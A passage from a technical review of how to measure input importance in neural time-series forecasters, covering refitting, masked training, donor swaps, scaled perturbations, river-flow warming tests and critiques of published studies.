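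Shuffling the input and then refitting avoids this problem. Both models have 336 inputs, so their expected errors are equal and temperature scores about zero. Hooker and Mentch report that keeping the number of inputs unchanged gives a better statistical comparison than dropping one. However, the test can still find an effect where there is none. Hooker and colleagues took ten correlated inputs and added others, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the ten but with no effect on the outcome. They shuffled the added inputs, refitted tree ensembles, and tested whether accuracy had changed. A sound test would find a change in about 5% of runs. This test found one far more often in many settings, especially when there were many added inputs. The trees had probably used the added inputs as extra noisy measurements of the real drivers, and shuffling broke the links between the added inputs and the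 original ten. When Hooker and colleagues instead replaced the added inputs with draws from their conditional distribution before refitting, the rate returned to about 5%. This version requires a model of the inputs as well as a new forecaster.

Refitting without one input at a time also understates the importance of inputs that can replace each other. The remedy is to remove the whole group at once and refit, as the Comillas benchmark did with all the lags of a driver. The analyst can also start from a small model and add inputs one at a time, but the order then matters because the first of two identical channels to enter gets all the credit.

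### The price of a refit

Scoring each of 336 inputs with five training runs per model takes 1,685 runs, including five for the full model. If the analyst treats each past day of load and each other channel as one group, there may be only 13 groups. Leaving out one group at a time then takes 70 runs, and leaving out each pair of groups takes another 390.

Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, use less computation than a full refit by setting the unwanted inputs to their means and training the full network for a small number of further steps. The score starts at the feature ablation value and moves towards the full refit value as training continues. In the example of the two seven-day means, ablating $a_t$ gives a score of $7s^2$ and refitting without it gives $1.9s^2$. The refit moves the coefficient of the other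 mean from −7 to −1. If training stops halfway, at −4, the score is $3.1s^2$, so stopping too soon overstates what the input adds. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the extra training with a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights. Both methods have theoretical guarantees for very wide networks, which may not carry over to a given forecaster.

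### Random seeds and small differences

The same network trained from different random starting weights ends with different errors. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) trained one forecaster with five seeds on an hourly electricity-transformer data set. At a horizon of 720 steps, its mean squared error was 0.468 with a standard deviation of 0.013. At 192 steps, the standard deviation was 0.001. If removing an input raised the error by 0.005, about 1%, an analyst would need about 54 runs of each model at the long horizon, but only one at the shorter horizon, for the rise to be twice its standard error.

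Other forecasters vary by similar amounts. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) reports standard deviations mostly between 0.003 and 0.009 on six data sets, with errors of about 0.17 to 0.49. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeated both training and the choice of settings with three seeds, for five architectures on four data sets. The gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.007 and a maximum of 0.052. The leading architectures stayed the same, but the exact rankings changed. Retraining ablation is similarly reliable for inputs with large effects, but a ranking of several inputs that each change the error by 1% may mostly reflect differences between seeds.

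Retraining with more random seeds does not remove the uncertainty from having only one test period. If the test year had a mild winter, removing temperature may increase forecast error by an unusually small amount, however many networks the analyst trains.

### Temperature in the bike-rental data

Hooker and colleagues used hourly bike rental data to compare ordinary permutation importance with a version that refits the model after shuffling an input. They trained a random forest on 14 inputs to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals, and ranked the inputs both ways. Many inputs had similar ranks, but temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance and quite low after refitting. They point out that an analyst who chose inputs by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly harming later analysis.

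The data set also contains a "feels-like" temperature, the month and the season, which can replace most of what temperature contributes. The year has fewer substitutes, and it carries the growth in rentals between the two years of data. Temperature's low rank therefore means that a forest trained without it could recover most of the accuracy from the other columns, not that cyclists or the original forest ignored the weather. The comparison doesn't show how much of temperature's high rank under shuffling came from extrapolation and how much from real use, because shuffling would also rank it high in a forest that used it sensibly. The comparison also covers only one data set and one kind of model, and a neural network might rely on the two temperatures in different proportions.

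### A seven-day mean in epidemic data

Health agencies publish case counts and then revise them as late reports arrive. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) predicts the final figure from the early ones. The model is a linear quantile regression with a lasso penalty, not a neural network, but its inputs resemble those of many forecasters. They are the seven-day mean of the latest reports, the corresponding means for one day and seven days earlier, the size of recent revisions, and calendar terms. Tang and colleagues removed each group of inputs in turn, refitted the model, and compared the errors at each reporting delay, the number of days between an event and the report.

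| Data | Frequency | Result of the removals |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue, Puerto Rico | weekly | Dropping the "seven-day mean" did the most harm |
| Influenza-like illness, United States | weekly | Dropping the "seven-day mean" did the most harm |
| Share of positive COVID-19 antigen tests | daily | The mean helped to stabilise the forecasts |
| COVID-19 cases, Massachusetts | daily | At a few delays, some reduced models matched or slightly beat the full one |

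Tang and colleagues attribute the Massachusetts result to sampling variability and to overlap between the lagged values and the smoothed averages. On any report date, the newest seven-day mean and the previous day's mean share six days of data, so a model without the newest mean lacks only the latest day's count. The differences between models are also uncertain because the comparison covers one state for about a year, and neighbouring days share most of their data.

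The large losses in the weekly data have a different cause. The weekly model uses the latest preliminary count reported for the week it is forecasting instead of an average over days. Dropping that input leaves only counts from earlier weeks. The weekly results therefore provide little evidence about whether smoothing helps.

### Adding groups of inputs in swine disease forecasts

Halev, Martínez-López and colleagues (2023), in *Infection prediction in swine populations with machine learning*, predict whether a disease test on a pig farm will be positive. In their main models, the inputs summarise the previous 60 days. They first used permutation importance, but warned that it can give every member of a correlated group a low score, or give the whole group's importance to one member. They therefore also trained models on combinations of inputs and averaged the gain from adding each one. With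 three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $M$ for the accuracy of a model trained on the inputs in its subscript, the gain from $a$ is the average of

$$M_{abc}-M_{bc},\qquad M_{ab}-M_b,\qquad M_{ac}-M_c.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are identical, $a$ gets credit only in comparisons where $b$ is absent. Removing one input at a time from the full model would give both a score of zero. The method is close to a Shapley value, except that it weights every comparison equally.

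The first of Halev and colleagues' two farm systems has 219 inputs, so fitting a model to every subset of them would require $8.4\times10^{65}$ models. They grouped the inputs by source instead. The distances to neighbouring farms added 12.5 percentage points to balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative tests), while production records from finishing farms and from sow farms added 4.9 points each. In the second system, past test rates added the most, 3.6%, more than twice the gain from records of pig movements.

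Past test rates also show how a retraining test can mislead about an input's usefulness beyond one data set. In the first system, a simple rule based only on each farm's test history scored 0.883, better than any of the machine learning models. Halev and colleagues removed the test rates because many farms there had almost all positive or almost all negative samples. The test rates were informative in that data set but would probably have been less useful elsewhere.

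They also refitted a neural network in the second system without the movement records or any input derived from them. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Disease | Cross-validation, with | Cross-validation, without | Later test data, with | Later test data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive and respiratory syndrome | 0.640 | 0.644 | 0.523 | 0.462 |
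| Epidemic diarrhoea | 0.765 | 0.789 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| Influenza A | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.687 |
| *Mycoplasma* pneumonia | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.573 |

Removing the movement records slightly raised all four cross-validation scores but lowered three of the four test scores, although Halev and colleagues describe all four test scores as worse. The records began only in January 2021, so 72% to 88% of the training samples lacked them, whereas every test sample had them. The cross-validation differences are also smaller than the spread between folds, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 for the network with the records. An operator who relied on cross-validation might have dropped the movement records just before they became more useful.

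### A refitted model is a different model

The main objection to all these tests, made by Fisher and colleagues, is that they compare two different models. The refitted network has never been in use, so it cannot explain why an operator's current network forecast a peak. Hooker and colleagues accept that refitting "changes the estimand", the quantity that the score estimates.

Retraining is reasonable if the question is about the information in the data. An operator deciding whether to renew a weather subscription will retrain the forecaster if the feed ends, so the refitted model is the relevant one. The answer still depends on the type of network, its settings and the amount of data, because the removed input looks more valuable when the network can't extract the same information from the remaining inputs.

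A small increase in error after removing an input and retraining does not mean that the original model ignored the input. Suppose a forecaster adds the readings of two weather stations, each with unit variance and a coefficient of 1, and the readings correlate at 0.96. Refitting without the first station raises the squared error by only $1-0.96^2\approx0.08$, because the new model gives the second station a coefficient of 1.96. If the first station fails and the operator substitutes its average reading without refitting, the squared error rises by 1, almost thirteen times as much. The forecaster can therefore do without the first station with little loss of accuracy, but only if it is refitted.

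An analyst can separate these cases by also running feature ablation on the original model. If ablation changes the forecasts a lot but refitting without the input raises the error only a little, the model used the input but could have done without it. If both changes are small, the model probably made little use of the input. A large ablation effect and a lower error after refitting suggest that the network had fitted noise in the input.

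### Training once with hidden inputs

Another approach is to train a single network to forecast with or without each input. The analyst can then hide an input and measure the change without retraining.

Hertel and colleagues train SHAPformer, a Transformer, with random parts of its input hidden. A Transformer combines information from different positions by giving each a weight, called attention. SHAPformer sets the weights of hidden positions to zero, so later layers receive nothing from them. It treats each of the seven past days of load as one group and each of the other channels as its own group. Each group has a 50% chance of being hidden in each training example.

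After training on load data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, the network can forecast from any of the $2^{13}=8{,}192$ combinations of its 13 input groups, which is enough to compute exact Shapley values. An explanation takes 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard method that fills in missing values at random. Each additional group doubles the number of combinations, so 20 groups would have over a million, and the analyst would have to sample them.

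SHAPformer lost little accuracy on the TransnetBW data. Its root mean square error was 265.9 MW, against 263.1 MW for an ordinary Transformer with the same architecture. That gap is less than a third of the standard deviation over five training runs, which was over 9 MW for both models. The small loss is surprising because SHAPformer, with 13 groups, receives a complete input in only one training example in 8,192. The main drawback is training time, which was 12 to 13 times that of the ordinary Transformer and about twice that of the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

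In load forecasting, SHAPformer's most important input was past load, followed by the weekday and the hour. Temperature, month and holidays mattered less, and rain hardly at all. Explanations of the ordinary Transformer put more weight on the hour and weekday and much less on past load. An ordinary network always has the calendar and can take the daily and weekly pattern from it. SHAPformer has to forecast without the hour or weekday half the time, so it also learns to read the pattern from past load.

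Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are therefore true to both the model and the data, because the network learns to use whichever correlated inputs are available. Its accurate explanations on artificial data support this. But the ranking applies only to SHAPformer and doesn't show what the ordinary Transformer relies on. Part of the difference between the two models' explanations may also come from the explanation methods, since those for the ordinary Transformer fill in missing inputs with mismatched values. When SHAPformer hides a day of load, it also hides that day's weather and calendar values. Hertel and colleagues assume this has a negligible effect, but it could somewhat increase the importance assigned to past load.

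Masked training approximates a separate refit for every combination of inputs, but it uses one set of weights for all of them. If the masked network forecasts worse without temperature than a network trained only for that case, temperature will seem more important than it is. An analyst can check this by training separate networks for a few combinations and comparing their errors with the masked network's.

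Some pretrained forecasters accept incomplete inputs. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, computed Shapley values for two of them, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, on recent TransnetBW data without further training. They divided the inputs into temperature, sunlight, the holiday marker and four stretches of past load, and withheld these seven groups in 128 combinations. Both models forecast about as well as a Transformer trained on several years of TransnetBW data.

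Chronos-2 replaces missing loads with zeros and a marker that distinguishes them from measured zeros. TabPFN-TS treats the past hours as rows of a table and learns from them again for every forecast, so leaving out the temperature column is close to refitting without temperature. Withholding the latest day of load is a less natural test for either model because it leaves a 24-hour gap just before the forecast, and that day's score may partly measure how well the model handles gaps.

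## Controlled perturbations of trained forecasters

Refitting and masked training show how well a forecaster can predict without an input. To learn how a network already in service responds to an input, an operator has to change the input and run that same network. Instead of shuffling inputs one by one, the operator can choose a change that keeps related inputs consistent with one another, or one that corresponds to a specific event, such as a warmer week or a dry year.

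### Swapping correlated inputs together

For the two seven-day means, shuffling $a_t$ alone gave a squared error of $14s^2$, while taking both means from the same other day $u$ gave $4s^2$. The joint swap has a smaller error because its forecast, $y_u-y_{u-7}$, is a change that occurred in another week. This forecast and the target are independent and each have variance $2s^2$, and the error is the sum of the two variances.

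More generally, an accurate forecaster that receives another sample's complete input has an error of about twice the target's variance. If swapping only part of the input gives a larger error, the altered forecasts are further from the truth than a real forecast for a randomly chosen day would be. The score of $14s^2$ is 3.5 times the error from a complete swap.

The analyst must decide which inputs to move together. Some groups follow from how the inputs were built, such as the seven-day means or the hour and its sine and cosine. Others need a statistical measure. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) group channels by a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships, then cut each group's history wherever its distribution shifts. They warn that these groups reflect statistical dependence, not cause. Each group also gets only one score, and this method put the two drivers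 in the wrong order in the simulation where their positions were known.

### Related, useful and used

*Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, from September 2026, uses donor swaps to test whether three meanings of "important" identify the same channels. A channel is related to the target if its values correlate with the target's later values. It is useful if adding it to a predictor that already has the target's history lowers the error. It is used if swapping its history raises the error of a particular trained network.

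The study covers nine data sets. Four record road traffic at 170 to 883 sensors, and the others cover electricity (321 channels), solar power (137), weather (21) and electricity transformers (two sets with seven channels each). The input window is 96 steps long. To measure usefulness, the researchers fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, to four summaries of each history: the last value, the means over 3 and 12 steps, and the change over 12 steps.

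They first swapped channels in iTransformer, a network that represents each channel's whole history as one unit and combines the channels with attention. The table shows the percentage rise in squared error at the last step of the horizon. The final column gives the average over the single channels they tested.

| Data and horizon | All other channels | Target's own history | One other channel |
|---|---|---|---|
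| Electricity, 192 | 53.3 | 432.0 | 0.029 |
| Electricity, 336 | 7.8 | 305.7 | 0.127 |
| Solar, 336 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 4.612 |
| Solar, 720 | 19.4 | 12.4 | 8.783 |
| Transformers (hourly), 720 | 4.0 | 82.1 | 0.368 |
| Weather, 720 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.048 |

On Electricity at horizon 192, swapping all 320 other channels together raises the error by half, while swapping a single channel raises it by only 0.029% on average. An analyst who swapped channels one at a time would therefore conclude that the network ignores the other channels. Even 320 effects of that average size would add up to only 9.3%. The joint effect is about 1,800 times the single one, which is what a linear forecaster would show if it spread its weight evenly over 43 interchangeable channels. This is only a rough guide, because the single effect had a standard deviation of 0.325 over random seeds. On Solar, single channels have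 sizeable effects, and the other channels together matter more to the last step than the target's own past does.

The channels that the ridge regression found useful were barely more important to iTransformer than randomly chosen ones. Across eight combinations of data set and horizon, swapping the channels chosen for each horizon raised the error over the whole horizon by 3.3% on average, compared with 2.8% for random sets of the same size.

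The main comparison adds TimesNet, a convolutional network, and TimeMixer, which mixes the series at several time scales. The researchers used the same 512 test windows, 393 pairs of target and source channel, and 16 donor mappings for each network. Each mapping pairs every window with a donor window a fixed number of places further along the list, at least an eighth of the list's length away. Because every channel uses the same mappings, differences between channels don't come from differences in which donors were chosen. The score is the average percentage rise in squared error over the whole horizon.

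The next table shows how accurate each network was and how reproducible its channel ranking was. The last two columns give the median rank correlations between rankings from two halves of the donors and between rankings from different quarters of the test windows.

| Data and network | Test error | Halves of donors | Quarters of test windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, iTransformer | 0.164 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
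| Electricity, TimesNet | 0.195 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Electricity, TimeMixer | 0.166 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Solar, iTransformer | 0.256 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Solar, TimesNet | 0.308 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Solar, TimeMixer | 0.280 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Transformers, iTransformer | 0.486 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Transformers, TimesNet | 0.543 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Transformers, TimeMixer | 0.566 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The networks' rankings differ widely, and the random choice of donors can't explain this because each network's ranking is fairly stable when the donors change. The median rank correlation is −0.09 between iTransformer and TimesNet, −0.01 between iTransformer and TimeMixer, and 0.10 between TimesNet and TimeMixer. On Electricity, iTransformer and TimeMixer are almost equally accurate, so accuracy gives little indication of which channels a network uses, as Fisher and colleagues argued for models in general.

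On Electricity, each network's ranking changes so much between parts of the test period that disagreement between two networks may partly reflect this instability. The study also doesn't compare several training runs of the same architecture, so it can't separate disagreement caused by architecture from disagreement caused by random initialization.

How useful a channel was to the ridge regression also did not match how much the networks used it. The median rank correlation between this usefulness and the swap scores was −0.35 for iTransformer, 0.03 for TimesNet and 0.05 for TimeMixer. Some mismatch is expected when inputs are correlated. The regression scores each channel when it is added to the target's history alone, so two nearly identical channels both look useful, while a network that has both may use either one.

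The researchers then tested whether forcing a network to use the useful channels improves it. In ridge regression, choosing channels separately for each horizon beat one shared choice in 21 of 32 conditions, by 5.2% on average. When they restricted iTransformer's last attention layer to the same kinds of selection, the horizon-specific choice was better in 11 of 20 conditions, by only 0.2% on average. A channel's usefulness to one kind of model is therefore weak evidence of its usefulness to another.

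A forecaster may also use different channels for different forecast steps. For one iTransformer with a fixed horizon of 720, the channel rankings for steps 96, 192, 336 and 720 had pairwise correlations of only 0.15 to 0.48.

Even swapping all the other channels together breaks their links with the target's own history. The donors need not come from the same hour of the day, so the other solar channels may show noon while the target's history shows night. TimeMixer reacted strongly to this kind of mismatch on Solar, where swapping all the other channels raised its error by a median of 1,015%, which takes a typical error of 0.28 to about 3.1. This exceeds the yardstick of twice the variance, which is about 2 because the channels are standardised, so the swap probably overstates how much TimeMixer depends on the other channels in normal operation. The researchers use the figure only to check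 that the network responds to other channels.

### Finding the hours a network uses

Whole-history swaps don't show which part of the history matters. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, extend the swap with a method called TIME, which works through one channel at a time:

1. Swap the channel's whole history with that of other samples, and test whether the error rises by more than chance would explain.
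2. Search for the longest early stretch whose swap causes only a small share of that rise, and do the same at the late end. What lies between them is the important window.
3. Reorder the values inside that window and test whether the error rises again.

The last step distinguishes a network that uses the average level of recent hours from one that uses their trend. If the order of the hours doesn't affect the forecast, the network needs only the set of values.

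In 100 simulated classification problems with ten channels of 20 steps, TIME found 93% of the relevant channels, and 3.7% of the channels it reported were false. Shuffling single values found 84%, and 16% of the channels it reported were false, even though Sood and Craven gave that method the number of channels to report. The simulation generates each channel separately, so it doesn't test the hardest case, correlated channels. It also uses formulas with added noise terms as models instead of trained networks.

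Sood and Craven also applied TIME to an LSTM that uses a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will die in hospital. TIME marked 31 of the 76 channels as important, nearly always in the most recent hours. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original LSTM scored 0.838, and one retrained on only those channels and hours scored 0.836. Twenty LSTMs trained on randomly chosen channels and windows averaged 0.801. The channels and hours TIME selected therefore contain nearly all the information the task needs, but the original network could still have used other channels that carry the same information.

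Smooth inputs make TIME's window slightly too short. If an accurate forecaster averages 24 nearly identical hours, swapping the first $k$ of them raises the squared error by $(k/24)^2$ as much as swapping all 24, as with ablation. In the intensive-care application, the search dropped a stretch at either end if swapping it caused less than 2.5% of the total rise. Swapping three hours causes 1.6% of the rise and swapping four causes 2.8%, so TIME would cut three hours from each end and report a window of 18 hours.

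A bigger problem for load forecasting is that TIME looks for one continuous window. If a network uses the same hour yesterday and the same hour last week, the window would cover everything in between. Sood and Craven acknowledge this limit and that their swaps break the correlations between channels. Swapping part of a history also leaves breaks where the swapped values meet the original ones, as blocked shuffling does. Reordering smooth values creates jumps too, so a network that reacts to sudden changes may wrongly seem to depend on order.

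### Small scaled changes

Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, bring in no values from elsewhere and instead alter the recorded ones slightly. To change step $t$ by a fraction $\alpha$, they change each nearby value $x_i$ to

$$x_i'=x_i\,(1+\alpha\,w_p\,w_a),\qquad w_p=\exp\!\Big[-s\Big(\frac{i-t}{w}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad w_a=\frac{\min(x_i,x_t)}{\max(x_i,x_t)}.$$

The weight $w_p$ decreases with distance from $t$ and is zero more than $w$ steps away. The weight $w_a$ reduces the change where $x_i$ differs greatly from $x_t$. With their settings of $w=2$ and $s=1$, and with $\alpha=0.1$, a flat load record rises by 10% at step $t$, by 7.8% one step away and by 3.7% two steps away. The largest jump between neighbouring steps is then 4.1% of the load, compared with 10% if only step $t$ changed.

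The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Forecast from the original window.
2. Alter the window for each of several values of $\alpha$, here ±1%, ±5% and ±10%, and forecast again.
3. Measure the change in some property of the forecast, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at 15:00.
4. Divide by the distance between the original and altered windows, reverse the sign for decreases, and average.

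Unlike permutation importance, the result has a sign. The procedure can also shift the whole window by a fraction of its mean, increase its variance or steepen its trend. These changes preserve more of the window's shape and match questions an operator might ask, such as how a generally higher load last week would change the forecast.

Kreuzer and colleagues tested seven forecasters, including a naïve baseline, on ten data sets such as sales, rainfall, exchange rates and transformer measurements, using 20 input steps to forecast 20 steps. They mapped how each input step affects each forecast step for every trained forecaster and data set, then sorted the maps by eye into six patterns. Errors in the table are relative to the naïve forecast, which scores 1.

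| Pattern in the map | Cases | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate positive and negative regions | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals in the last seasonal period only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Only the last input step matters | 24 | 0.96 |
| All effects have the same sign | 8 | 0.97 |

Kreuzer and colleagues take the patterns as indicators of accuracy, but the patterns also vary with the data set. On exchange rates, for example, no network did much better than the naïve forecast, and relying on the last value is the right strategy when a series moves almost at random. Comparisons within a data set are more informative. On monthly rainfall, the most accurate network, MultiPatchFormer, showed diagonals twelve months apart, while the much less accurate SegRNN relied mostly on the last month.

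The method also shows links between channels when applied to one channel at a time. In iTransformer on the hourly transformer data, changing one channel shifted the forecasts of two others more than changing those channels' own histories did. Scoring all 20 input steps takes only 120 altered forecasts per window, whereas ShapTime, a Shapley method, would need over a million if it scored each step separately.

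Kreuzer and colleagues found that doubling or halving $\alpha$ hardly changed the ratio of output change to input change. PAX-TS therefore behaves much like a smoothed gradient and is just as hard to interpret when inputs are near-copies that never change separately. The formula also assumes positive values. It would not change a temperature of 0 °C or an average value in a standardised channel, so the analyst should add a fixed amount to such inputs instead of a percentage.

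As with ALE, near-copies that come from one raw series can be handled by altering that series and recomputing the inputs. In the seven-day example, raising today's value by one unit then raises the forecast by 1, raising the value from a week ago by one unit lowers it by 1, and changing any day in between has no effect. These responses exactly match those of the target, $y_t-y_{t-7}$.

### Warming and drying a river basin

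Sometimes the analyst knows roughly how the real system would respond to a change in its inputs, and can test whether the forecaster responds similarly. The best-developed tests of this kind use networks that forecast river flow from rainfall and temperature. If a basin without glaciers gets the same rain but warmer air, more water evaporates and the river should carry less.

Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, tested LSTMs with warming of up to 4 °C. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian basins often forecast more water under warming, but one trained on more than 500 basins across the United States did so less often. This suggested that varied training data might solve the problem.

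Wi and Steinschneider's later paper, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (2024), examines both the size and direction of the response in 212 basins around the Great Lakes. It compares two formulas for evaporative demand, the amount of water the air could take up. The Hamon formula uses only temperature, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also uses radiation. They give almost the same values on past data, but at 4 °C of warming the Hamon values are about 16% higher. Most hydrologists consider the Priestley–Taylor values more realistic.

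Three conventional models based on water storage and flow responded as expected, predicting a median loss of river flow of 17–25% with Hamon demand and 6–9% with Priestley–Taylor demand. The LSTM predicted a 20% loss even with Priestley–Taylor demand, although it had been more accurate than the conventional models on past flows at basins left out of training. Its inputs included both temperature and evaporative demand, and it responded mainly to the rise in temperature and little to the smaller rise in demand.

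The network trained on 531 basins across the country did no better, with a median loss of about 25%. It takes solar radiation as an input instead of evaporative demand, and the median correlation between daily temperature and solar radiation in its basins is 0.85. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of basins with similar rainfall. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less river flow and 20% more evaporative demand, but also about 9% more solar radiation. They calculated that 4 °C of warming would raise evaporative demand by a median of only 11.5% if solar radiation stayed at its past values.

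The network thus seems to have learned the effect of temperature and radiation rising together, and to have applied it when only temperature rose. The test required the slope with radiation held fixed, but the network's response was close to the conditional mean. Wi and Steinschneider offer this only as a possible explanation and did not retrain the network on data in which temperature and radiation vary separately. Still, it fits the evidence well, and it implies that training on a wider range of basins does not help if the inputs remain correlated across them.

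This example also shows that related inputs should not always be moved together. The projections that matter for future water supplies combine much warmer air with little change in sunlight, so a scenario based on them has to break the historical correlation between temperature and radiation. The test should show whether the network can still forecast well under those conditions. Raising both inputs together would instead have kept them close to the training data, where the network might have forecast well.

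Changing more inputs together did not always help either. The Great Lakes networks also receive fixed descriptions of each basin, such as its average temperature and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. When Wi and Steinschneider updated these to match the warmer climate, the networks forecast more river flow in 15–40% of the basins. The national network remained stable, probably because its training data covered a wider range of climates.

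An LSTM constrained to conserve water and to keep evaporation losses within the demand responded to the two formulas much as the conventional models did. Conserving water alone did not produce this agreement. But the conventional models are also simplifications, and they disagreed on whether low flows would rise or fall, so they are a better guide to average flow than to droughts.

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns such scenarios into pass-or-fail tests on generated weather, with criteria set in advance from what a physical basin must do. A released LSTM from the family behind a global flood-forecasting system failed 6 of the 11 tests that apply to models that output only river flow. The table shows five of the failures and one pass.

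| Change to the weather or basin | What should happen | What the LSTM did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C warmer, same rain | Runoff falls by at least 0.10 per unit of added evaporative demand | Fell by 0.088 |
| Two years without rain | Runoff keeps declining | Stayed near 0.3 mm a day |
| Largest storm made up to ten times larger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% ran off |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total runoff changes by at most 5% of the rain | Fell by 8.4% |
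| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Runoff is never lower afterwards | Fell by up to 0.18 mm a day |
| 60 mm storm on wet ground instead of dry | More runoff | 16.4 mm more |

The LSTM narrowly failed the warming test. Its response went in the right direction for both warming and cooling but was too small in three of five runs, whereas the networks of Wi and Steinschneider responded too strongly. The LSTM's response grew when Li and colleagues let the basin's normally fixed climate description change with the weather. Some of the network's sensitivity to climate therefore lies in that description, and a test that alters only daily temperature misses it.

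The dry years and the giant storm lie far outside the training data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always separate a violation of physics from the effects of unfamiliar inputs. They ran the LSTM on an invented basin, setting some of the basin's characteristics to the training average and deriving missing inputs such as radiation from the rest of the weather. The failures therefore can't be attributed to the network alone. Twenty-two conventional models also failed many of the tests, passing 76% of those that applied to them, compared with 74% for seven models that use machine learning.

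Training can change how a forecaster responds to perturbed inputs, even if its architecture stays the same. Li and colleagues tested a network that conserves water by design at five saved stages of training. It failed two tests after 27 passes through the training data and six after 2,707. An operator who retrains a forecaster regularly would need to repeat the scenarios after each retraining.

Correlated weather inputs can also make explanations of these networks misleading. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* finds that in snowy regions, LSTMs wrongly attribute river flow from snowmelt to evaporative demand. Demand and snowmelt both rise in spring, so the association predicts well, but the physical effect of demand is the opposite, since evaporation removes water.

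Researchers disagree about how much these failures should limit the use of LSTMs in climate studies. Martel (2025) presents LSTMs as a promising alternative to traditional models under significant warming. Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025), who studied a lowland river in Germany, conclude that LSTMs need physical restrictions to behave plausibly beyond the climate of their training data. They also question a standard evaporation formula that works well in the present climate, so good results on past data did not guarantee a sound response to warming for the traditional method either.

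## How published forecasting studies use and read these methods

The seven applied studies below, all but one from 2025 and 2026, cover river flow, a nuclear reactor, air pollution, wind and solar power, and electricity load. In most of them, the researchers trained a model, ranked its inputs by shuffling or a similar method, and read the ranking as an account of what drives the forecast. They had no known response of the real system to check their reading against, whereas researchers who test a river forecaster with warmer air know roughly how a real basin responds.

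### One temperature record in four columns

In *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction*, Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani (2026) forecast the daily flow of the Ajichay River in northwest Iran from January to June. Their model combines five LSTMs that read the last two to six days. Its 17 inputs include temperature, snow cover and rainfall in four altitude zones, the previous day's runoff, and the mean and standard deviation of runoff over three days. They ranked the inputs by shuffling, by gradients, and by the size of the weights that connect each input to the LSTM's gates, which control what the network remembers. The table gives the ranks of some inputs.

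| Input | Shuffling | Gradients | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day mean of runoff | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Three-day standard deviation of runoff | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Previous day's runoff | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Temperature, zones 1 to 4 | 16, 17, 14, 15 | 9, 7, 5, 10 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Rainfall, zones 1 to 4 | 8, 9, 12, 13 | 15, 14, 16, 13 | 1, 13, 6, 8 |

The four temperature inputs almost certainly come from a single record. Zone 2 is 1.95 °C colder than zone 1 in mean, maximum and minimum. Zones 3 and 4 also differ from zone 1 by fixed amounts, 5.20 and 8.95 °C, to within rounding. Saadatfar and colleagues rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, which removes a fixed difference, so the LSTMs receive the same numbers four times. The rainfall inputs look like multiples of one another, because each zone's maximum is about 14% above that of the zone below. Rescaling removes that difference too.

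In a linear model, four copies of an input with equal weights would each score only a sixteenth of their joint score. The four temperature columns rank last when shuffled, but this doesn't show whether the network ignores temperature or divides its weight among the copies. The gate weights are no more reliable, since they rank rainfall in zone 1 first and rainfall in zone 2 thirteenth, although the two columns appear to hold the same numbers.

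Saadatfar and colleagues conclude that recent runoff and the season matter most. Shuffling and gradients both support the conclusion about runoff, but the ranking of the three runoff inputs means little, because a network given several days of runoff can nearly compute the three-day mean. They also conclude that temperature and snow cover by altitude point to local climate effects on runoff. The temperature inputs can't support this, because they differ between zones only by a constant. It is also unclear what the shuffling scores measure, because the paper describes permutation importance as removing each input from the model.

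### Judging a group by its members

In a pebble-bed reactor, balls of fuel move slowly through the core, and operators learn about its state mainly from the balls that come out. Kolaja, Jantzen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting and forecasting reactivity and flux using long short-term memory models*, trained LSTMs on simulated operating histories. The networks predict the distribution of neutrons and power in the core, and its reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from balance. Their inputs cover eight time steps, usually of 6.5 days each, and include the operator's settings and several measures of burnup, the share of the fuel's atoms that have already split.

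The inputs with the highest permutation importance for reactivity included fuel insertion, the average burnup of the discharged balls and the number of balls discarded. Kolaja and colleagues give a physically reasonable explanation, suggesting that the network detects when many balls are near the discard limit, after which fresh fuel enters and reactivity jumps.

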